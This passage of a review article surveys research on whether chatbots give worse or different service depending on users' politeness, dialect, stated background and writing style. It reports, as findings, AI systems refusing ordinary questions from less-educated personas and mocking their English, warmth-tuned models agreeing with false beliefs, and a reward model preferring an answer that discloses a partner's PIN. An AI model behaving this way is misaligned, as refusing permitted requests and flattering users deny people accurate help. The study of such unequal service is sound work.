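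That is weak evidence about current chatbots. DistilGPT2 dates from 2019, had no instruction training, and has 82 million parameters, about a hundredth as many as the small assistants in the cooking study. Any good text predictor should follow a courteous sentence with elegant writing, whether or not politeness has a special role in attention, and a sophisticated answer can still be wrong.

### Replies that fit the text before them

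Models may respond to manners partly because they are trained to predict text. On a cookery forum, someone who writes "Could anyone explain why you score duck skin? Thanks in advance!" may get a paragraph about fat and heat, while someone who writes "duck score how deep" may get "3 mm". A model trained on many such exchanges could learn to answer each kind of question with the kind of reply that usually follows it.

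People write more when they try to be polite. Pei and Jurgens (2023), in *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, asked 257 Americans to make work emails sound more polite, and the new versions had 26 per cent more words. But this finding is about the length of polite messages, and the theory depends on those messages getting fuller replies.

Indirect evidence also suggests that models learn manners from text before anyone rates their answers. In *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production*, Zhao and Hawkins (2025) had models choose what a character would say about someone's performance, from eight options such as "It was bad" and "It wasn't terrible". They compared these choices with those of people in an earlier study. For one large Llama model, the correlation with people's choices was 0.66 before its developers trained it to follow instructions and 0.73 afterwards.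 For a large Qwen model, it rose from 0.65 to 0.66. Most of the humanlike pattern was therefore present before this training. However, the experiment did not test how models respond to a user's manners.

Other findings count against prediction as the main cause. If it were, models trained on broadly similar text should respond to manners in similar ways, but Yin and colleagues found that extreme rudeness in Chinese lengthened GPT-3.5's replies and shortened GPT-4's. Alavi and colleagues found slightly shorter replies to polite messages, although the forum example suggests they should be longer. Dobariya and Kumar also cite work by Yauney and colleagues in which a test's similarity to the training text did not predict how accurately a model answered it.

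Later training may override whatever the models learned from forums, so for today's chatbots this explanation remains a conjecture. A direct test would be to train two small models on the same questions and answers, paired so that full answers follow polite questions in one model's data and blunt questions in the other's. If both models then treated polite users the same way, that would be strong evidence against the explanation.

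### How a rater's taste becomes a model's habit

Raters' preferences can produce a style effect through preference tuning only if they depend on how the request is worded. If raters preferred full answers for everyone, tuning would make all answers fuller. But a rater may feel that a crisp reply suits "Next step" and a chatty one suits a cook who says thank you.

Tuning can turn a mild preference like this into a fixed habit. Suppose 60 per cent of raters choose the short answer after blunt requests. A reward model typically records this as a score difference equal to the logarithm of the odds, ln(60/40), or about 0.41. Tuning then favours higher-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. In theory, the best balance multiplies the odds of a short answer by e^(0.41/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. If β is 0.1, the odds rise about sixtyfold, and a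 model that gave blunt users short answers half the time would do so 98 per cent of the time. Real training may stop well before that point, but it pushes in the same direction, and the 40 per cent of raters who wanted the full answer have almost no influence on the result.

It therefore matters who the raters are. In another part of their study, Pei and Jurgens had 506 Americans rate the politeness of 3,718 emails on a scale of one to five. The table shows how ratings of the same email differed between groups, after allowing for the other characteristics the researchers recorded.

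| Raters | Compared with | Difference in rating |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 50–54 | Aged 18–25 | +0.31 |
| Black | Asian | +0.19 |
| White | Asian | +0.06 |
| College degree | High school only | −0.15 |
| Women | Men | −0.04 |

By these estimates, a college graduate aged 18 to 25 would rate the same email about 0.45 points lower than someone aged 50 to 54 who left education after high school. That is more than half the 0.8-point gap between the deliberately polite versions and the originals. A company that hired mostly young graduates as raters would train its model on a stricter idea of politeness than many of its users have. But the raters judged emails from an imagined colleague, and they may judge a chatbot's answers differently.

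Reward models are sensitive to the variety of English they are given. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on African American Language, also called African American English. They took 1,843 requests, each with a better and a worse answer, and used a set of rules to convert the grammar and spelling into the dialect. After the conversion, the models picked the better answer four percentage points less often on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of the 17.

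One reward model preferred a refusal when a request for a partner's iPhone PIN was in mainstream English, but preferred an answer that supplied a number when the request was "What my partner iPhone PIN?" All 17 reward models also scored replies in mainstream English higher than replies in the dialect, even when the request was in the dialect.

The conversion rules may have caused part of this, because they produced odd spellings such as "uploat", and a reward model could be giving lower scores to strange text rather than to the dialect. Mire and colleagues also tested 2,365 pairs of texts in which people had written both versions. Six of the reward models scored the mainstream version higher, and nine scored the dialect higher. However, those texts were mostly social media posts with no request attached, so they were less like what a reward model normally scores.

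Researchers have shown that politeness ratings vary with the rater's background, and that reward models can score the same content differently when its language changes. These studies do not show that raters or reward models favour fuller answers for courteous users. A fairly easy test would be to give a reward model a short and a full answer to the same question, and change only how politely the question is worded. Raters' taste could not be the cause of a style effect if the reward model's preference never changed, or if the effect was just as large before preference tuning as after it.

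### Copying the user's way of writing

People who talk to each other gradually adopt similar sentence structures. Kandra, Demberg and Koller (2025), in *LLMs syntactically adapt their language use to their conversational partner*, tested whether GPT-4o does the same. They gave 17 copies of the model different ways of speaking and had them discuss in pairs what makes a good day. The researchers took grammatical constructions from the second half of each conversation and checked whether the other speaker had used them in the first half.

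The odds that a grammatical construction had already appeared in the same conversation were about 22 per cent higher than the odds of finding it in an unrelated one. In recorded telephone calls between people, the figure was 26 per cent. In a further 506 conversations between two of the GPT-4o copies, their grammar grew more alike throughout, fastest near the start. Nobody had told GPT-4o to adapt. Kandra and colleagues suggest that it does so because it generates each message from the whole conversation so far, including its partner's exact words.

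There is good evidence that GPT-4o copies grammar, at least when it talks to itself. *Syntactic Complexity Convergence in Dialogue* (2026) still calls it a new question whether people and models match each other's sentence complexity as two people do. People may not adapt much to chatbots. For *Mind the Style*, Derner, Kučera and colleagues (2026) had participants ask either a friendly or a direct chatbot for directions across a map, and found little sign that participants took on its style.

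Copying matters to users if it affects the help they get. A reply can match someone's grammar and still contain every fact they need. If the model also copied length, a cook who typed three words might get back only "Score the skin", with nothing about how deeply. Copying warmth would fit Quan and Chen's finding that less polite questions drew less positive answers, but Kandra and colleagues did not measure warmth or length. Alavi and colleagues' results suggest that courtesy alone has little effect on length. To test whether models copy length, researchers would have to shorten the user's message without removing courtesy or content, then measure whether the reply gets shorter too.

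### Inferring who the user is

A model might also infer the user's age, education or class from their manners and adjust its answer accordingly. For example, it might pitch its answer at an older professional if the request is elaborate and formal, or at a child if the request is a misspelled fragment.

In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) looked for such inferences inside Llama 2, an open model from Meta. They used language models to write thousands of conversations with imaginary users of known age, gender, education and social class. Then they trained probes, simple programs that predict a fact about the user from the numbers inside a model as it processes a conversation. The probes were right 94 to 98 per cent of the time.

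Chen and colleagues also changed those numbers by adding 8v to the model's internal state at ten of its layers, where v is the direction that separates, say, richer users from poorer ones. They asked 30 questions for each characteristic, and GPT-4 correctly identified which kind of user the researchers had set in 93 to 100 per cent of the pairs of answers. Llama 2's original answer to one question was that a traveller could reach Hawaii on direct or connecting flights. When the researchers set the user's class to low, its answer was that there were no direct flights. This is clearly worse service, because the poorer user gets false information.

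But the success of the probes is weaker evidence than it seems. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reports that a program that only counted words and short strings of letters in the same conversations did almost as well, without access to Llama 2. Chen and colleagues' main probes did slightly better than this program on age, gender and class, and slightly worse on education. The instructions were to make each conversation reflect a trait such as the user's gender, so it is unsurprising that the imaginary users' words revealed these traits. The probes may therefore have been detecting typical words rather than any conclusion the model had drawn about the user. The same doubt applies to *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025), in which probes reached 100 per cent accuracy on introductions that stated or hinted at the user's background.

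The doubt doesn't apply to the experiments that changed the model's internal state, because those changed its answers. More recent work has found similar effects in several families of models. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026), researchers altered a model's internal estimate of the user's intent, and this changed whether it refused the same harmful request.

Models can therefore hold information about the user that affects how they answer. But none of these experiments tested whether manners change that information, for example whether leaving out "please" makes a model represent someone as younger or poorer. Researchers could test this by asking one question in several styles and using the probe to read the model's estimate of the user each time. If the estimate changed with style, they could hold it fixed and ask again. Any remaining effect of style on the answers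 would need another explanation.

### Taking a hint literally

A user who hints at a request may get a worse answer because the model responds to the literal words. A cook who writes "My sauce seems rather thin" probably wants to know how to thicken it. A reply explaining why sauces are sometimes thin would be accurate but not very useful. If this happened often, it would mostly harm people whose communities consider it rude to say openly what you want.

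There is little direct evidence that current chatbots make this mistake often. Zhao and Hawkins review earlier tests of indirect requests and implied meanings and report that modern models often come close to human performance. But most of those tests were multiple-choice, and a model that can pick the right interpretation from a list may still fail to act on it in conversation. Mehta and colleagues cite a study by Andersson and McIntyre in which ChatGPT had moderate success with irony, metaphor and indirect speech but struggled with subtle social cues.

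People's habits suggest that serious misreadings are uncommon in English. Šekrst and Karlić found that by 2025 ChatGPT users named the action they wanted in fewer than half of their task requests. Users would probably have gone back to naming the action if ChatGPT had kept misunderstanding them. But many of those requests were fragments or pasted text, which are easier to interpret than a courteous hint. A model may also be worse at interpreting hints in a language in which it is less proficient.

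A test would have to separate misreading a hint from missing information. "My sauce seems rather thin" leaves out the kind of sauce, so it should be compared with a direct request that is equally vague, such as "Thicken my sauce". If both got equally useful answers, the indirect wording would not explain a poor answer to the hint.

### Does tone change how much computing a model does?

Dobariya and Kumar suggest that tone affects how much some models reason before they reply. These models do more hidden reasoning for problems that seem hard. In this account, a threat makes Gemini 2.5 Flash reason more, which improves its answers, while a plain question gets a quick reply. They suggest that a threat has the opposite effect on GPT-5-nano, because it might resemble an attempt to get round the safety rules and divert effort into checking for that.

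They call these modes speculative, and their main support is that Flash Lite's response times varied by as much as 40 per cent between tones, but longer prompts or busy servers could also cause delays. In their July experiment, the Gemini models' accuracy still varied with tone when hidden reasoning was switched off, so hidden reasoning can't have caused those differences, though it may have contributed to the earlier ones. A simpler explanation is that the rude prompts ordered the models to be brief.

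Dobariya and Kumar also note that the Gemini models send each token through only some of their parameters, known as experts. An insult and a compliment could therefore pass through different experts, but that is different from switching how long the model reasons. Google could test whether tone does that by counting the hidden reasoning tokens each tone produces, and equal counts would mean that it does not.

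### The manners of the models themselves

Models have their own habits of politeness, which affect how well users understand them. In a second experiment, Zhao and Hawkins asked 156 people and three models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a large Llama) to write feedback on performances such as a talk or a song. Another 156 people compared the feedback and preferred the models' versions 66 per cent of the time.

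Yet the models kept hedging when they praised a good performance, whereas people mostly dropped negative politeness, such as hedges and indirect wording, and simply said nice things. Zhao and Hawkins warn that readers may take hedged praise as a sign that the work was worse than the model meant. They also found almost no difference in wording or politeness strategy between the answers people preferred and the ones they rejected, and guess that people may just have picked whichever sounded nicer. If raters in preference tuning do the same, they will reward a pleasant manner whether or not it makes the answer clearer.

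A friendly manner can help people get things done. In Derner and colleagues' map experiment, people who used the friendly chatbot were more satisfied and found their destination more often than those who used the direct one. But the friendly chatbot also repeated its instructions when someone seemed confused, which would help in any tone. People who got written directions and no chatbot did best.

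Training a model to be warm can make it less accurate. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (*Nature*, 2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies in a warmer style while keeping the content the same. They trained five models on the rewritten replies and tested them on general knowledge, medicine, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. On plain questions, the warm models' error rate averaged 7.4 percentage points higher than the originals'. The table shows how this gap changed when the user's message contained more than the question.

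| Message | Extra errors after warmth training |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 points |
| With admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 points |
| With sadness | 11.9 points |
| With a mistaken belief | 11.0 points |
| With a mistaken belief and an emotion | 12.1 points |

In one example, a user says they feel down and think the Earth is flat. The original model corrects them, while the warm one offers sympathy and agrees. Users' expressions of anger, happiness or closeness made no reliable difference to how much accuracy the warm model lost.

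Ibrahim and colleagues ruled out several other explanations. The warm models did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except the smallest, which scored lower on the knowledge test. The warm models' answers were shorter, but controlling for length only reduced the gap from 7.4 to 7.0 points. The researchers also trained three of the models on "cold" versions of the same replies, which were direct, concise and neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, so the retraining itself was not the problem. Instructing a model to be warm, without retraining it, also lowered accuracy, but by less and not as consistently.

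Of all the work on causes, this experiment comes closest to creating a style effect through training. The researchers changed only how the models replied, and the quality of the answers then depended more on how the user wrote. But telling a chatbot that you are sad, unlike leaving out "please", adds information to the request. The change to the models' replies was also larger and more deliberate than an ordinary rater's mild preference for pleasant answers.

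Ibrahim and colleagues offer two possible reasons why warmth training made models less accurate, but test neither. People often soften the truth to be kind, so models may learn from human conversation that warmth and inaccuracy go together. Or raters may have rewarded warmth over correctness during preference tuning. All five models had already learned from human text and been further trained as assistants, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations. Repeating the warmth training on models that have only learned to predict text would help, because raters could not have caused any loss of accuracy in those models.

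## How does style compare with gender, race and toxicity as a source of unequal service?

Most research on whether chatbots treat people unfairly concerns gender, race and toxic language, and Elsweiler and colleagues note that researchers have rarely studied politeness in the same way. The better-known cases show roughly how unequal service can get, but their scales seldom allow a direct comparison. Several of these cases also partly involve style, because how people write reveals a good deal about them.

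### The same message under a different name

In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024), Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether ChatGPT treats people differently because of their names. They use "first-person fairness" to mean fairness towards the person using a chatbot. Earlier fairness research mostly concerned people whom a system judges, such as job applicants. A chatbot may know a user's name because the user typed it or because the software stored it from an earlier chat. At the time, ChatGPT had access to the user's name in about 15 per cent of chats.

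The team took real opening messages from ChatGPT users and generated replies to each as if the sender had a typically female name, then a typically male one. GPT-4o then compared the replies. Its ratings of GPT-4o mini's replies showed no reliable difference by gender or race on nine qualities, including accuracy, completeness and clarity.

Eloundou and colleagues also looked for harmful stereotypes. One user had asked for projects in "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering, and a stereotyped model would suggest teaching to a woman and engineering to a man. Chance produces some pairs of responses like that, so they subtracted the pairs that reversed the stereotype. If 3 pairs in 1,000 fitted it and 2 reversed it, the net rate would be 0.1 per cent. In random chats, every model newer than GPT-3.5 Turbo had a net rate below 0.1 per cent. Requests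 for stories produced the most stereotypes, with a net rate above 2 per cent for GPT-3.5 Turbo and below 1 per cent for the others.

Across 100,000 messages, GPT-4o also found subtler differences. It judged the reply to the female name simpler in 52.1 per cent of pairs and more concise in 51.3 per cent, where 50 per cent would mean no difference. These figures are not very reliable, because its judgements of simplicity agreed with people's only 58 per cent of the time.

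Preference tuning seems to have removed much of the bias. On the tasks compared, stereotypes were roughly 3 to 12 times as common before tuning as after it.

OpenAI still uses a version of this test. It tested GPT-5.6, a much newer model, on more than 600 prompts that had drawn heavily biased replies from GPT-4o mini. The user gives a name such as Brian or Ashley, then makes a request such as "Write a fairytale". The score covers only gender stereotypes. OpenAI divides it by ten to estimate the rate in ordinary use, because the prompts are much harder than the usual ones.

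Neither version can detect unfairness caused by style, because only the name changes. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that different groups write differently and about different things. A model that ignored names could therefore still give men and women unequal answers to their own messages.

### The same question in another dialect

Dialect resembles communication style more closely than a name does, since it is present throughout a message. In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) compared how language models judge speakers of African American English and of standard American English. Every model was more likely to assign the African American English speakers to less prestigious jobs, to convict them of a crime and to sentence them to death.

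These were constructed exercises in which the model judged someone, so they aren't evidence about the help users get. In them, larger models, and models trained with human feedback, showed less open prejudice but more of the hidden kind that dialect brings out. OpenAI found that training reduced stereotypes based on names. Together, the two results suggest that training can make a model careful about explicit labels without making it fair to people whose background shows only in their writing.

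Fleisig, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT*, gave GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 texts by native speakers of ten varieties of English, including standard American, standard British and Nigerian English, and had native speakers rate the replies. Raters scored replies to the eight non-standard varieties 25 per cent worse for demeaning content, 19 per cent worse for stereotyping, 15 per cent worse for condescension and 9 per cent worse for comprehension. When the researchers asked the models to imitate the writer's style, the replies showed less understanding and were especially prone to stereotypes. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) makes a similar claim about German.

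In *Assessing Dialect Fairness and Robustness of Large Language Models in Reasoning Tasks*, Lin, Mao and colleagues (2024) tested whether users also get fewer correct answers when they write in dialect. They hired 13 speakers of African American English to rewrite 1,216 problems in mathematics, logic, programming and planning. The speakers checked each other's versions for naturalness, and other people checked that no number or condition was missing. The table gives the percentage of problems solved by some of the models tested.

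| Model | Standard English | African American English | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.2 | 71.6 | 11.6 points |
| GPT-4o, told to reason step by step | 82.6 | 78.4 | 4.3 points |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 66.3 | 59.9 | 6.4 points |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.5 | 81.0 | 5.5 points |
| o1 | 89.2 | 86.6 | 2.6 points |

GPT-4o's large gap comes mostly from planning problems. It solved 78 per cent of them in standard English but only 31 per cent in African American English, and this drop accounts for about four-fifths of all the correct answers it lost in the dialect. On the other problems, the gap was about 3 points. Telling a model to reason step by step doesn't reliably narrow the gap. It raised GPT-4o's planning score in African American English to 66 per cent, but widened the older GPT-4's overall gap from 6.7 to 11.5 points.

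OpenAI's o1, which reasons before answering without being told to, had a much smaller gap than GPT-4o, though it was still statistically significant. Lin and colleagues ran these tests in late 2024, and all the models they tested are now old. Current models commonly reason in the same way, so they may treat dialect speakers more evenly than GPT-4o did, but this is a guess until someone repeats the test on them.

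The dialect's grammar does not explain the whole gap. When Lin and colleagues automatically inserted typical dialect features into the standard problems, scores fell less than they did with the human rewrites. They attribute the rest to conversational norms, which would make the gap partly a style effect. The speakers may also have made some problems vaguer in ways the checks missed.

### Users who say who they are

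In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) put short self-descriptions from imaginary users before multiple-choice questions. One user, Alexei, comes from a small Russian village, had little schooling and writes, "I speak English but not fancy, yes?" On a test of common misconceptions, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and a small Llama 3 model all gave fewer correct answers to less educated users and to non-native speakers than when there was no description.

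Alexei's description combines labels (Russian, little schooling) with a style (imperfect English), so either could have lowered the scores. The researchers also tested pairs of descriptions with very similar wording and the same hobbies, changing only the level of education. The table shows the percentage of science questions that each model got right.

| User's self-description | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Llama 3 8B |
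|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2 | 95.6 | 88.7 |
| American, highly educated | 95.4 | 94.1 | 67.4 |
| American, less educated | 96.2 | 91.7 | 74.3 |
| Iranian, highly educated | 96.0 | 94.8 | 77.0 |
| Iranian, less educated | 95.4 | 69.3 | 66.0 |

Claude's accuracy was about 25 points lower for the less educated Iranian than for the highly educated one. The two wrote in nearly the same way, so most of the gap must come from what the description said about education. GPT-4's accuracy hardly changed. Llama 3 was less accurate with any description than with none, and less accurate for the highly educated American than for the less educated one. The extra text probably interfered with its answers, and a researcher who tested only less educated users could easily have mistaken that effect for prejudice.

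Some of Claude's losses came from refusing to answer. Across the study, it declined 10.9 per cent of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6 per cent when it was given no description of the user. When asked which day of the cycle ovulation usually occurs on, it replied that the question was unrelated to the user's interests, such as fishing and folk music. Poole-Dayan and colleagues also read replies in which the models had not chosen an answer. They judged Claude's language condescending, patronising or mocking 44 per cent of the time for less educated users, and less than 1 per cent of the time for highly educated ones.

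Several of the mocking replies imitated the user's broken English. GPT-4o's tendency to copy its conversation partner's grammar seems harmless by comparison, but the two may be related, because imitation can become caricature when a model exaggerates what it copies.

The researchers admit that the descriptions were caricatures, and few people introduce themselves before asking a chatbot a question. But a chatbot that remembers earlier conversations could store similar facts about a real user. The three models date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures show how badly a chatbot could behave then and may not apply to the versions of Claude people use now.

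### How patients describe their symptoms

Medical advice is a more realistic test of style, because patients do write anxiously, dramatically or in slang. *The Medium is the Message* (Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues, 2025) reworded patients' messages, aiming to keep the medical facts the same, and compared the models' advice. *Even a small typo can throw off AI medical advice* (Medical Economics) reports that models told patients to manage their condition themselves 7 to 9 per cent more often after the changes. HealthDay (2025) reported that typos, extra spaces and slang all had this effect, and that the changes were more likely to alter the advice given to women.

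If slang changes the advice given to women more often than the advice given to men, women can get worse service even when both sexes use slang equally often. An estimate of unfairness based only on how often each sex uses slang would show no gap in that case.

A follow-up study by some of the same researchers, *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), compared how ten physicians and five models decided whether patients should look after themselves at home, see a clinician, or have a test or referral. GPT-4o rewrote the cases to swap or remove the patient's gender, or to make the patient sound uncertain or "colourful", meaning more emotional or colloquial. For a related collection of cases, *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025), the researchers asked for wording that would "make the patient sound more expressive".

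A decision counted as correct if it matched the one that at least two of three doctors made on the original case. GPT-4o was right on 91.7 per cent of the originals, slightly more often than the average doctor. Colourful wording lowered its accuracy by 10.1 percentage points and that of Qwen2.5, an open model, by 15.9. For GPT-4o, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.3, changes of tone did more damage than changes of gender. However, the researchers changed tone in only two of their four sets of cases and gender in all four, so differences between the cases may explain part of the gap.

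A more colourful message may also describe a different condition. Someone who writes that their head is killing them might well be in more pain than someone who reports a headache. Gourabathina and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only cases where the doctors' majority decision stayed the same after the rewrite. Averaged over the changes of gender and tone, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 3.6 points and Qwen2.5's by 13.0, while the doctors' rose by 0.8. The comparison favours the doctors, because the cases were chosen for the consistency of their decisions. The models' losses still matter, though, because their advice changed in cases where most doctors saw no reason for it to.

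The two studies found errors in opposite directions. Altered wording led to more advice to stay at home in the first study and to more unnecessary care in the second. The studies used different cases and standards, and models can err in different directions. Wrongly advising a patient to stay at home can mean a missed illness, while unnecessary care wastes time and money. One chatbot may therefore recommend too much care to a person who writes emotionally, while another recommends too little.

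### Abusive chatbots and wrongly flagged users

Research on toxicity covers chatbots that produce abusive text, such as the demeaning replies that Fleisig and colleagues recorded, and filters that mistake harmless messages for abuse. The filtering problem has more to do with style, since a filter has to judge a user by their words.

Sap and colleagues found in 2019 that automated systems flagged African American English as offensive more often than other English. Hofmann and colleagues cite that work among known cases of language technology disadvantaging the dialect's speakers. A filter typically scores each message and blocks those that score above a set level. If it has learned to associate a dialect's ordinary words with abuse, it will block harmless messages in that dialect more often.

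Even rare filtering mistakes add up over a year. Suppose a filter wrongly blocks 1 in 200 harmless messages in standard English and 1 in 100 in a dialect. Someone who sends 20 messages a week would have about five blocked a year in standard English and ten in the dialect. A blocked message gets no answer at all, which is worse than the slightly shorter answer a blunt request might get.

Filters can also fail for whole languages. If a chatbot screened requests with a detector as poor at Hindi as the one Mehta and colleagues used, it would block many harmless requests from Hindi speakers.

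The 2019 finding predates today's chatbots, so their filters may behave differently. A modern chatbot may judge a message in context and recognise that "this sauce is a bloody disaster" is a complaint about the sauce. But a filter that reacted to single words would block more of men's messages than women's, even if it treated every dialect equally, because men swear at chatbots more. Such a filter would rarely block messages that are merely blunt, such as "Next step".

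### A woman's name or a woman's way of writing?

Only a few experiments vary a label and a style together, which is the fairest way to compare them. In *It's How You Ask*, Van Koevering and Field (2026) took 427 real requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters and had GPT-4 write two versions of each. One used features that linguists have found more often in women's English: hedges such as "maybe", tag questions such as "isn't it?", "we" instead of "I", and expressive adjectives such as "lovely". The other was more direct. In a further test, they also asked for the document to be signed with a typically male or female name.

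The name made no measurable difference, but the wording affected what the models wrote. GPT-4 and three smaller models generally produced plainer emails and job applications, with shorter words and a lower reading level, in response to the style associated with women. These documents were also less formal. Van Koevering and Field describe them as shorter too, but word counts differed reliably only for GPT-4's emails.

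Polite wording in the requests had no such effect. The versions written in the style associated with women contained between 7 and 60 times as much polite wording as the direct ones, yet the resulting documents were about equally polite. The researchers suggest that models match politeness to the kind of document rather than to how the request is worded. This agrees with Alavi and colleagues' finding that "please" made little difference to the quality of replies.

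Plainer writing may not be worse, since an easily read email could serve its purpose better than one full of long words. The researchers relied mostly on formulas and did not ask employers or colleagues which documents they preferred. In their example, one request directly asks the chatbot to compose an email, and the other begins "Let's compose an email together". The reply to the second opens with a friendly remark to the user before the draft. If the formulas counted such remarks, the answer would score as less formal even when the email itself was just as formal.

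Van Koevering and Field suggest that the models may use style as a proxy for gender, but their evidence is weak. They found that a probe inside a Llama model could tell the two styles apart 98.8 per cent of the time, and male from female names 71.7 per cent of the time, but that the model represented style and gender largely independently. If hedges worked by signalling to the model that the writer was a woman, a woman's name should have had a similar effect, and it had none. The models more likely respond to the wording directly, though women who hedge would get plainer documents in either case.

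### The results side by side

The table adds Dobariya and Kumar's May 2026 test of polite prompts to the main results. The gaps can't be ranked by size because they are in different units, and even those given in points of accuracy come from different questions.

| Study | What varied | Outcome | Gap | Models | Users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eloundou and colleagues | Male or female name | Harmful stereotypes; quality of replies | Under 0.1% of random chats for models after GPT-3.5 Turbo; none reliable in quality | Six from OpenAI, up to o1 | Real messages, assigned names |
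| Fleisig and colleagues | Variety of English | Native speakers' ratings | 9% worse for comprehension, 25% worse for demeaning content | GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 | Real speakers' texts |
| Lin and colleagues | Dialect | Problems solved | 11.6 points for GPT-4o, 2.6 for o1 | 13, up to o1 | Test problems rewritten by real speakers |
| Poole-Dayan and colleagues | Stated education of an Iranian user | Science questions right | 25.5 points for Claude, 0.6 for GPT-4 | GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 | Invented |
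| Gourabathina and colleagues (2026) | Colourful wording | Agreement with doctors | 10.1 points for GPT-4o, 15.9 for Qwen2.5 | GPT-4o and four open models | Real and constructed cases, rewritten by GPT-4o |
| Van Koevering and Field | Style associated with women or men | Plainness and formality of documents | Plainer and less formal; none for names | GPT-4 and three open models | Real requests, rewritten by GPT-4 |
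| Dobariya and Kumar | Polite opening or none | Exam questions right | From 1.3 points worse to 2.1 better when polite | GPT-4o, GPT-5-nano, two Gemini 2.5 models | None |

Comparisons within one study are safer. In both experiments that changed gender labels as well as wording, the wording generally mattered more, so style can affect an answer more than a gender label does. But the wording changes went well beyond adding or removing "please", and most of the table, including the two studies from 2026, covers models that are now old.

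### A label, a habit and a clue

Users can often withhold their name or nationality, and a developer can hide either from the model without changing what the user wants. But every message has a style, and changing it means rewriting the request.

Style can also lead to bias by gender or race in at least two ways. A model might infer a user's background from their wording and apply a stereotype, or it might handle some wordings worse, which would disadvantage the groups that use them more. Hofmann and colleagues' results fit the first explanation, since dialect changed how the models judged the speaker. Van Koevering and Field's results fit the second better. The effect on users may be the same, but hiding names or instructing the model not to infer a user's gender would not prevent the second kind of bias.

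If chatbots respond less well to a style, how much a group loses depends on how consistently its members use it. Elsweiler and colleagues cite research in which women tended to hedge and men to make direct requests when they used ChatGPT for tasks. But in the two collections of real prompts that Van Koevering and Field examined, only 5.1 and 2.1 per cent of full-sentence prompts contained a hedge. If women hedged in 7 per cent of their requests and men in 3.5 per cent, and hedging made a useful answer ten percentage points less likely, women would get useful answers about a third of a percentage point less often than men.

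Dialect could produce a much larger gap, because someone may use it in every message. If one person always wrote to GPT-4o in African American English and another never did, the difference between them on problems like those in Lin and colleagues' study would be the full 11.6 points. Many speakers switch to standard English when they type, which would reduce their loss but take extra effort.

Politeness is probably closer to hedging, since "please" is uncommon in real prompts and has little effect on accuracy. Bluntness is much more common, but it separates groups less sharply if nearly everyone is terse with a chatbot. The risk of unequal service is greater for an uncommon style used mostly by one group, whose members use it all the time.

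### Why politeness has had less attention

Part of the explanation is probably practical, since researchers who study names could borrow a method from social science. Eloundou and colleagues point to a 2004 experiment in which Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers fictitious job applications, and those with white-sounding names received 50 per cent more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. Researchers can change a name and leave the rest of the application intact, but making a request blunter can remove information as well as courtesy. They also first have to decide what counts as blunt in each language.

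Employers and landlords have excluded people because of race and sex, so there were known injustices to look for in a new technology, and laws that made companies look for them. No comparable law protects people from getting worse service because of impolite wording. A less complete answer is also harder to notice than an insult, because users can't see the fuller answer that someone else got.

Many people advise users to reword their prompts to get better answers, though they would be unlikely to advise a woman to change her name for the same reason. Manners may seem more a matter of choice than gender, but Van Koevering and Field object that habits such as hedging are largely unconscious and learned from a culture, so this advice puts an unfair burden on the people who have them.

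In 2024, Eloundou and colleagues listed users' writing style among the subjects researchers should study next. The fairness test that OpenAI reported for GPT-5.6 still varied only the user's name.

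## How can unequal service by style be measured?

A fairness test for style could work much like OpenAI's test for names, except that researchers would change the wording of each request instead of the user's name. They would need wordings that real groups use and data on how often each group uses them.

Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025), in *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, set out a method for dialects that carries over well to style. The tester picks a chatbot, collects realistic requests, rewords them, sends in every version and compares the quality of the answers. This requires no access to the model's inner workings, so outsiders can test a company's chatbot too. A test of style could go as follows:

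1. Give people from two communities the same tasks, such as appealing against a parking fine, and record what they type to a chatbot.
2. Reword each request in the main styles that people used, keeping the details the same.
3. Ask members of each community whether someone there would write each version, and whether it still asks for the same thing.
4. Send every version to several models, more than once, in fresh conversations.
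5. Score the answers on what the person needed, without telling the scorer which style each answer responds to.
6. Compare the scores question by question, then calculate how much of the difference would reach each group.

Harvey and colleagues tried their method on Rufus, Amazon's shopping chatbot. They used a rule-based program to convert Amazon's sample questions into five varieties of English, then removed capitals and punctuation and added typing errors. This gave them 720 prompts. Rufus gave significantly more wrong answers to questions in African American, Indian and Singaporean English than to those in standard American English.

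The researchers also traced many of the errors to questions that left out "is". When a question about a product included the word, as in "Is this jacket machine washable?", Rufus got 6 of 108 wrong. When the question left it out ("This jacket machine washable?"), in 25 of 36 cases Rufus searched for other products instead of answering. Leaving out "is" is a regular feature of African American English, but hurried speakers of standard English do it too, so the same fault could affect terse users of any background. Amazon may have corrected it since.

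### Changing the wording and nothing else

Matched rewriting fails if the versions differ in more than the researchers intended. Harvey and colleagues found this problem in tweets that Hofmann and colleagues had used to show prejudice against speakers of African American English. Paid workers had translated the tweets into standard English, and had been told to correct the punctuation, spell out abbreviations and remove emoticons. Many also removed swear words they had been told to keep. In more than a tenth of the pairs, the original contained more swearing than the translation. Some of the apparent prejudice against the dialect may therefore have been a response to profanity or informality.

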